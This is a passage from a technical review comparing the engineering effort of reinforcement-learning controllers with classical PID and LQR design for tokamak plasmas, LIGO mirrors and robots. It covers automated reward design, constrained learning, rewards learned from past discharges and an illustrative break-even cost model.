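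HARBOR automates more of the work. Its agents set up the simulator, build the task, write the reward, choose randomisation ranges and tune the learner, and each stage must pass a check before the next begins. Li, Jin and colleagues compared its rewards with those of Eureka and REvolve, a later method, giving all three the same language model, computing time and task code. The last column gives results on physical robots.

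| Task | Eureka, simulated | REvolve, simulated | HARBOR, simulated | HARBOR, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 0% | 0% | 88.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Insert a drawer | 0% | 36.3% | 93.9% | 6 of 10 |
| Lift a box with two arms | 99.7% | 93.2% | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 9 of 10 |

HARBOR succeeded at stacking partly because people had supplied it with rules of thumb. It used them to build a reward in stages, each of which starts only when the previous one is complete. The other two methods searched from scratch. When HARBOR designed the stacking reward again with notes from its first attempt, the time fell from 4 hours to 30 minutes.

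*ENPIRE* (2026) runs the trials on real robots. Its coding agents operate eight two-armed stations, where they reset the scene, try a policy, check the outcome and revise. They reach 99% success on tasks such as cutting a zip tie. *SimEX* (2026) notes that this approach depends on carefully engineered resets, success checks and safety monitoring. Its own agents practise in simulation first. So do the agents in *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), which revise rewards after simulated failures and test only selected policies on real robots.

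A tokamak allows far fewer trials than a robot bench. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) trained its policies on about 50,000 samples from the DIII-D tokamak but tested them on a learned model of the plasma, because time on the machine was not available at short notice.

### Limits in place of weights

Some of the trial and error goes into weights that nobody can derive, such as how much sideways force cancels a given drop in drag. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces such a weight with a limit. The learner maximises the return $J_r$ while keeping a cost $J_c$, for example the average sideways force, below a value $d$:

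$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

A common way to solve this is to maximise $J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d)$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that the program adjusts itself. The program raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it towards zero while the policy stays below. The designer still chooses the limit $d$, but it is in physical units, so a structural engineer can supply the value. In this form the limit applies to an average, so a policy may exceed it briefly. A coil current that must never pass a certain value therefore still needs a hard bound.

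The limits can also be inputs to the policy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work on shutting down a plasma in which one policy adapts to different operating limits without retraining. That policy's goal, a current below 2 megaamperes, remained fixed. In another approach, reported by Li, Luo and colleagues, language models write requirements as logical statements about signals over time. A program then fits the numbers in these statements to successful runs and discards the statements that those runs do not support.

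### Past discharges in place of tracking terms

In October 2025, Wu and colleagues replaced their hand-written tracking reward for the HL-3 tokamak with two signals learned from 1,115 discharges that PID controllers had run between 2023 and 2025. With the earlier reward, each new target shape had needed its own policy.

The first signal rewards progress. A network turns the seven numbers that describe a plasma into a point in a 16-dimensional space and learns to place the points so that the distance between two of them approximates the time needed to get from one plasma to the other. If $z_t$ is the present plasma and $z_g$ the target, the reward is the part of each move that points towards the target:

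$$r_{\text{progress}} = \frac{(z_{t+1}-z_t)\cdot(z_g-z_t)}{|z_g-z_t|}$$

For small moves this is the reduction in distance, so it works like the EXL-50U height reward with a learned measure of distance.

The second signal rewards the policy for behaving like the old controllers. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the recorded discharges. It outputs a value $D$ between 0 and 1, which is high when the behaviour resembles the recordings, and the signal is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The team adds the two signals, giving progress double weight.

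They trained one policy this way and compared it in simulation with three specialist policies, each trained on the target of a single discharge. Each cell gives the average error in plasma current and height.

| Target discharge | New policy | Specialist for this target | Specialists for the other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5020 (300 kA) | 1.7 kA, 4.0 cm | 1.9 kA, 4.4 cm | 133 kA, 24 cm; 7.1 kA, 16 cm |
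| 6338 (500 kA) | 5.1 kA, 0.7 cm | 2.4 kA, 1.3 cm | 7.4 kA, 5.4 cm; 3.7 kA, 4.7 cm |
| 11638 (600 kA) | 3.1 kA, 0.4 cm | 3.9 kA, 0.9 cm | 80 kA, 3.0 cm; 3.6 kA, 1.0 cm |

The new policy matched or beat each specialist on its own target in most of these figures and avoided the specialists' large failures on the other targets. The test was mild, however. All the targets came from past discharges, and the discharge numbers of these three fall within the range that supplied the training data, so they may not have been new to the policy. The simulator is also a learned model. It had supported real experiments for about 400 milliseconds, but the tests in the table lasted 500.

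Even with the data, the team still chose the seven quantities, the two weights and the cut-off of 100 kiloamperes, and left out failed discharges and those that ended in major disruptions. The resemblance reward favours behaviour like PID control's, which makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the simulator but may also keep it from doing much better than PID. Past data can also replace only the simulator. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies on DIII-D records, but its reward is still a hand-written squared tracking error.

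### What people still supply

A reward-writing program needs a measure of success to choose between its candidates, and a flawed measure misdirects the search. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that judge robot tasks from images. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In another study they cite, about a quarter of the failed runs involved a success check that contradicted the instruction or added a condition to it. Success is easier to define for a plasma shape, since the designer can use the distance from the target. But distance leaves out mechanical strain, which led the EPFL staff to reject an early TCV policy.

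People also supply the simulator or the data behind it. Wu and colleagues recall an experiment on the Korean tokamak KSTAR in which a policy trained in a learned model drove the real plasma into a large tearing mode, because the model could not predict fast instabilities. In a tearing mode, magnetic surfaces break and rejoin, letting heat escape. HARBOR's agents could not find physical parameters that gave stable control in MJLab, one of the four simulators. The box-lifting policy trained there succeeded every time in simulation but in only 2 of 10 attempts on the real robot. HARBOR's users also had to provide recorded robot movements and feedback on the randomisation ranges for the transfer to hardware.

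Safety limits come from people as well. Seoung and Lee's program tunes the shaping, but they set the rule that a run ends if the water level falls below 17% or rises above 99%. DrEureka tests which physical conditions its first policy can handle, then uses the results to narrow its randomisation ranges. Without that step, 15 of 16 sets of ranges produced policies that were jerky or unsafe on the real robot.

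## Whether the work rivals designing a classical controller

Engineers who design classical controllers also write down goals, choose numbers by judgement and revise them when a control loop performs badly. Designing a reward function is therefore a disadvantage of reinforcement learning only if it takes more work than the classical design it replaces. Teams describe their effort but rarely record the hours spent on either. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from EXL-50U, where one team built three controllers for the same loop.

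### Two ways to prepare a tokamak discharge

In a 2023 talk, Tracey broke the classical method into four steps. Engineers choose which combination of coils will control each quantity, compute coil currents in advance, design the feedback loops, and tune their parameters.

The currents computed in advance are the feedforward part of the design. Engineers find them by solving an inverse problem, working out which coil currents would hold a plasma of a given shape. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at TCV. Engineers usually specify between 10 and 50 target shapes for a discharge, a code finds the currents for each, and the control system interpolates between them. The required coil currents depend on how pressure and current are distributed inside the plasma, which nobody knows beforehand, so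 the real shape misses the target by some margin.

The feedback loops have to correct the rest. Designers derive the shape controller from a linear model that holds only near one particular plasma, so for a discharge that changes a lot they prepare several sets of gains and switch between them, a method called gain scheduling. Sorokin and colleagues point out that a new pattern of failed sensors also means adjusting weights by hand between discharges.

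The learned workflow replaces some of these steps and leaves others in place:

| Stage | Classical | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Coils, vessel and plasma, usually simplified to linear equations | The same physics in a full simulator, plus models of sensors and power supplies |
| Goal | Target shapes and currents over time | The same targets, plus reward terms that score them |
| Feedforward | Inverse code | None; the policy produces the whole command |
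| Plasma shape | Reconstruction code during the discharge | Usually left to the policy, which reads raw sensors |
| Control law | Separate loops with gains and gain schedules | Training |
| Trade-offs | Gains and weights | Thresholds, combiner, stopping rules, randomisation ranges |
| Checks | Stability margins, simulation, test discharges | Simulation under disturbances, timing tests, test discharges |

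In the same talk, Tracey said that running the TCV policies on the machine "mostly just worked". Stable control had first required repeated changes to the reward, and the simulator had also needed upgrades.

### The model comes first in both

Building a trustworthy model takes much of the effort for both learned and classical controllers. For EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues used recorded plasma data to compute a new linear model for every 10 milliseconds of a discharge. They then simulated the machine's own PID law and compared the result with the recording. In one discharge the simulated plasma made large excursions or escaped, although the real one had only oscillated. The two agreed after the team multiplied the simulated height signal by 2.3 and added noise with a size and rhythm chosen for that discharge. Another discharge needed a factor of 2.6. Any controller designed on such a model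 depends on these corrections, whereas an engineer can tune a PID loop on the machine without a model.

LIGO's mirrors are unstable without control, so Buchli and colleagues had to measure the mirrors' response with the existing linear controller switched on. Shaking the mirrors too hard knocks the laser out of resonance, and recovery takes 30 to 90 minutes. The mirrors also need hours to reach a steady temperature, and every measurement takes time away from astronomy. A better classical design would have needed the same measurements.

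Learned controllers often depend on classical ones for their data as well. Sorokin and colleagues picked their 120 training shapes from more than 329,000 plasmas recorded at DIII-D between 2014 and 2020. Wu and colleagues trained their HL-3 policy on discharges that PID controllers had run. A team with a new machine would have no past discharges to draw on.

### Numbers that a classical designer sets

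An LQR designer states an objective just as a reward designer does. When Xing and colleagues added the accumulated error to their LQR controller, they gave it a weight of 300,000. With that weight, a one-millimetre error that has lasted 10 milliseconds adds three times as much to the objective through the accumulated term as through the height term. The weight affects how strongly the controller corrects lasting errors, and the designer has to choose it before solving the Riccati equation.

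The LIGO mirror loop lets us compare the number of design choices on a single task, because Buchli and colleagues also designed linear controllers for it by convex optimisation. Those designs needed about ten numbers: the weight between the two goals, the two edges of the observation band, the limit on command strength, the stability margin, a gain limit and the frequency where it applies, the steepness of the roll-off, the range of the instability's frequency, and the length of the history. The December 2024 reward alone contained 22 numbers, and the learned policy also needed a history length, randomisation ranges, a command limit and a discount factor. Learning therefore required at least twice as many choices, although 14 of the 22 reward numbers are filter frequencies that follow fairly directly from the specification.

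A reward with as many settings as a classical controller can still take far longer to tune, because the designer waits longer to see the effect of each change. A computer solves a small LQR problem almost instantly, and one simulated discharge then shows the effect of a new weight. After changing a reward threshold, the designer has to train the policy again, and may need several runs because two runs with the same reward can end with different policies.

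### One loop and three designs on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues tested PID, LQR and a learned policy on the same simulated height loop. The target rises by 50 millimetres, stays there and returns to zero, all within 250 milliseconds. All three controllers have a 190-volt limit, the same sensor noise and a one-millisecond measurement delay. The team designed the LQR controller and trained the policy on a model of one discharge, then tested all three on a model of another without retuning.

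The policy observed only the height and was trained with the one-line progress reward. Training lasted 100,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds each, or 10 seconds of simulated plasma. The target stayed at the midplane throughout training and moved only in the test.

| Controller | Settling time | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Equivalent constant error | Largest error | RMS voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
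| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 2.1 mm | 37.9 mm | 35.7 V |
| LQR | never | 96.07 | 31 mm | 51.2 mm | 37.7 V |
| Learned | 10 ms | 14.14 | 4.5 mm | 36.8 mm | 24.4 V |
| LQR with accumulated error | 79 ms | 9.20 | 2.9 mm | 37.9 mm | 36.8 V |
| Learned with accumulated error | 19 ms | 3.06 | 1.0 mm | 36.8 mm | 30.3 V |

The time-weighted error is the sum of each error multiplied by the time since the start, so late errors count most. A constant error $e$ over a window of length $T$ gives $eT^2/2$, the formula used for the fourth column.

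The plain learned policy settled first and used 32% less voltage than PID, but its accumulated error was more than twice as large. It could settle first despite the larger error because a controller counts as settled once its error stays within 5 millimetres for 20 milliseconds, and the policy's typical error of about 4.5 millimetres (fourth column) is just within that limit. The rule also ignores the first 10 milliseconds, so the policy's settling time is the lowest the rule allows.

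PID had lower tracking error than the policy until the team gave the policy the accumulated error as an input. The policy then tracked better than PID and still used 15% less voltage. LQR gained even more from the same addition, which cut its tracking error tenfold and took it from useless to slightly worse than PID. Much of the difference between good and bad results in the table therefore comes from integral action, a classical control idea that the designers added by hand to both the learned and the classical controllers.

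The PID row may understate what PID can do. When Xing and colleagues checked their simulator against the real machine, they used an integral time of 0.4 milliseconds, which they describe as identical to the experimental law. In the comparison they used 5 milliseconds, making the integral action 12.5 times weaker. They report no search over the PID gains or the LQR weights for this test, so a retuned classical controller might have done better. However, the policy with accumulated error kept its accuracy without retraining on models of all four discharges they tried, with equivalent constant errors between 0.6 and 1.0 millimetres.

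The team ran both the LQR controller and the learned policy on the real machine. LQR held the plasma for 600 milliseconds of one discharge, with a standard deviation of 6.2 millimetres and a total swing of 34 millimetres. The policy matched PID's accuracy with less voltage in the seven discharges the team compared closely. It is unclear whether the policy on the machine included the accumulated error.

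Those seven discharges don't test the problem that motivated the work, which is that PID on EXL-50U commonly leaves vertical oscillations of about 5 centimetres in diverted plasmas. A steady oscillation of that size would mean an average error of about 16 millimetres, several times PID's usual error in those seven discharges. The policy matched PID where PID was already working well. It is still unknown whether the policy would steady the plasmas that PID handles badly, and the loss of accuracy when the plasma current ramped down is not encouraging.

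For this loop, the learned controller needed little reward engineering and achieved similar accuracy with less control effort from the coil. But it needed a much more detailed model than PID did, and PID controlled the loop before and after each test.

### Where learning saves work

Classical control is hardest to beat when a single loop controls height. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when many quantities interact or the target keeps changing.

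The 2022 TCV team's claim that reinforcement learning takes less effort per new plasma shape has some support. The team kept the same training set-up between configurations and adjusted the reward only slightly, but did not report the hours either method took. It conceded that existing methods could probably have handled the two-plasma "droplet" experiment after a great deal of preparation. Besides changing the starting state and the reward, the team left plasma pressure out of the droplet simulations and varied each droplet's electrical conductivity separately during training. These choices took expertise in plasma physics, although they were probably quicker to make than designing estimators and gains for a plasma that nobody had controlled before.

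LIGO has the best-documented history of manual design outside fusion. Its engineers designed the existing mirror controllers by hand, mainly by pole placement, in which the designer chooses how fast each motion of the closed loop should die away. Over the years they also tried classical optimal control, which brought modest improvements. Buchli and colleagues call manual tuning labour-intensive and hard to adapt when ground motion or the heating of the mirrors changes.

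The "more than a decade" of improvements to this loop is not a measure of design hours, however, because it includes the slow commissioning of a detector that kept changing. The staff also deliberately prefer a safe controller to an optimal one, since a lost lock interrupts observation. The learned controller itself took more than two years to develop. Convex designs, which are also classical, came close to the learned policy in simulation, so part of the decade reflects the choice to design by hand rather than by numerical optimisation.

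The saving at GEO 600 was different, because the learned controller took over a weekly alignment job during its tests. A tuned PID controller did nearly as well in simulation, so most of the saving probably came from automating the job rather than from learning.

A policy that accepts its target as an input could save the most design work. Adishchev and colleagues describe how designers currently develop a discharge for a tokamak such as EAST. They propose waveforms, retune the controller, and simulate, and when the plasma is lost or a coil reaches its limit, they diagnose the failure by hand and start again. With the paper's policy, each new scenario takes one simulation and no tuning. Training took about 4 million simulator steps, equivalent to some 3,300 complete ramp-ups, and the resulting policy held the diverted plasma to the end in 58% of the test scenarios.

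The DIII-D policy of Sorokin and colleagues also takes its target as an input, but its accuracy falls towards the edge of its range. In simulation, the average boundary error rose from 2.0 centimetres for an ordinary shape to between 3.5 and 5.2 centimetres for the most extreme ones, and the X-point error reached 8.2 centimetres in the hardest case. Some of this loss is physical, since the power supplies were close to their voltage limits. But isoflux control was also more accurate at its own operating point, so the policy's generality comes with a loss of accuracy that a classical team may not accept.

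### Where learning adds work

Tracey, who worked on the TCV controllers, included a comparison of the two methods in the talk. The main rows, slightly reworded, are:

| Classical PID loops | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Tuning of several control parameters | Reward function engineering |
| Usually a clear link between a parameter and the controller's behaviour | A black box |
| Integral action nominally removes steady errors | No certainty of removing them |
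| Separate estimators and loops | One policy for the whole problem |
| Expertise goes into the problem definition and the controller | Expertise goes into the simulator, and people "just define reward functions" |

The first and last rows are in tension, because one lists reward engineering as a task but the other makes defining the reward sound like an afterthought. The second row matters most for effort. An engineer who sees a control loop oscillate can usually tell which gain to lower, but when a learned policy oscillates, the cause may be the reward, the randomisation ranges, the training algorithm or the simulator, and the designer has to retrain to find out.

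Each of those attempts takes a lot of computation. Even with episode chunking, Tracey and colleagues needed about 10,000 core-hours for one TCV task. The 2022 team had used 5,000 simulators for one to three days per policy, or 120,000 to 360,000 simulator-hours. At an assumed 4 cents per core-hour, the run with chunking costs about 400 dollars, which is minor next to an engineer's salary. The waiting is a bigger problem. A designer who gets one result a day can try perhaps 20 rewards in a month, and Tracey and colleagues report that complicated tasks could take weeks of training in the standard set-up.

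With early policies, a large change of target also meant training a new network from scratch. In a classical design, engineers would keep the position loops and recompute the coil currents, although a large change could require new gains too.

Learned controllers have not removed the need for classical ones. On TCV, standard procedures form the plasma and a conventional controller holds it until the policy takes over. The EAST policy relies on a conventional height controller throughout, and EXL-50U reverts to PID after the test window. The 2022 team also advised keeping a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate a disruption. So on present machines, most of the classical work is done before the learned controller is added.

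### A network inside a classical controller

Wang and colleagues, a team led from MIT and EPFL, avoided reward design by replacing only the inverse code on TCV with a neural network. The network takes the target shape and a few properties of the plasma, and returns the coil currents that should produce the shape. Classical loops still hold the plasma's position and total current, and drive the coils to the requested currents.

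Training needs no reward, because every example has a correct answer. The team ran the existing inverse code on about 2.2 million plasmas and trained the network to reproduce its results. The median error was 18 amperes per coil, and TCV tolerates measurement errors of a few tens of amperes. Since no example involves time, training avoids the slow step-by-step simulation that reinforcement learning requires. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes training one network for many kinds of plasma far more practical. In simulation, a single network controlled plasmas with an X-point below, above or at both ends.

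People still had to choose the ranges of shapes and plasma properties in the training data and how strongly the coils should compensate for stray magnetic fields. The method also still uses the reconstruction code, which supplies the plasma properties during the discharge.

In the first experiments, with an X-point below the plasma, the boundary was off by about 7 millimetres on average. The policies of Tracey and colleagues were off by 7 to 9 millimetres on the same machine for a simpler plasma. The remaining error was systematic, since nothing in the loop measures and corrects the shape error. The radial position, which does have a feedback loop, was off by only 1 millimetre. With two X-points, the network balanced a symmetric plasma better than TCV's standard loops and apparently better than a fast linear controller, though that controller relied on a simplified estimate of the balance.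 For an asymmetric plasma, isoflux control did better than the network.

One test also showed that any new controller, learned or classical, has to work with safety systems that other people designed around the old one. The team had programmed an early, gentle shutdown, and it began as planned. But the machine's protection system misclassified the fast drop in current as a disruption and switched off hardware, which then disrupted the plasma.

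### First-time cost and the cost of the next task

The arguments on both sides make more sense when the work of building the first controller is considered separately from the work of building each later one. Learning takes a lot of work before the first result: it needs a simulator fast and accurate enough for training, models of sensors and supplies, training software, a working reward, and a way to run networks in real time. Much of this can be reused. When Buchli and colleagues applied their method to a three-mirror cavity at Caltech as well as to the LIGO arm, they changed only the simulation and the reward, though the reward needed new thresholds and filters and a different way of combining the scores.

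Let $F_C$ and $F_L$ be the first-time costs of the classical and the learned approach, and $c_C$ and $c_L$ the cost of each scenario. Learning breaks even after

$$n = \frac{F_L - F_C}{c_C - c_L}$$

scenarios, provided that $c_L$ is smaller than $c_C$. None of these teams has published the four values, so the following calculation is purely illustrative, with invented costs in engineer-weeks. Suppose that the classical controllers take 20 weeks to build and the learned approach 40, on top of a model that both need. A new scenario takes 2 weeks by classical means. If the machine already has its classical controllers, those 20 weeks are spent either way, and the whole 40 weeks count as extra.

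| Situation | Extra first-time cost | Classical, per scenario | Learned, per scenario | Learning is cheaper from scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machine, and the policy replaces the classical controllers entirely | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Machine already has classical controllers | 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 27 |
| The same, with a further week of reward revision each time | 40 | 2 | 1.5 | 81 |
| One policy for all scenarios that works in 58% of cases, with classical design for the rest | 40 | 2 | 0.94 | 38 |
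| Familiar scenarios that the classical team prepares routinely | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

The fourth row uses the success rate from the EAST test and assumes that trying the policy takes a tenth of a week. Most of the time per scenario then goes to designing classical controllers for the cases where the policy fails, so a higher success rate would help far more than a quicker trial. If the policy always worked, learning would save time overall from scenario 22 onward.

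Reward revision has the strongest effect in the table. One extra week per scenario triples the break-even point, so it matters whether a new target needs a new reward or only a new input. The first row describes a machine that does not exist yet, because every learned tokamak controller so far has worked alongside classical ones. The last row may well describe most discharges on an established tokamak, where engineers already have control loops that tolerate small changes and a routine for computing coil currents. On such a machine, learning has to justify its engineering time on unusual plasmas, such as droplets and snowflakes, for which classical design takes much longer than 2 weeks per scenario.
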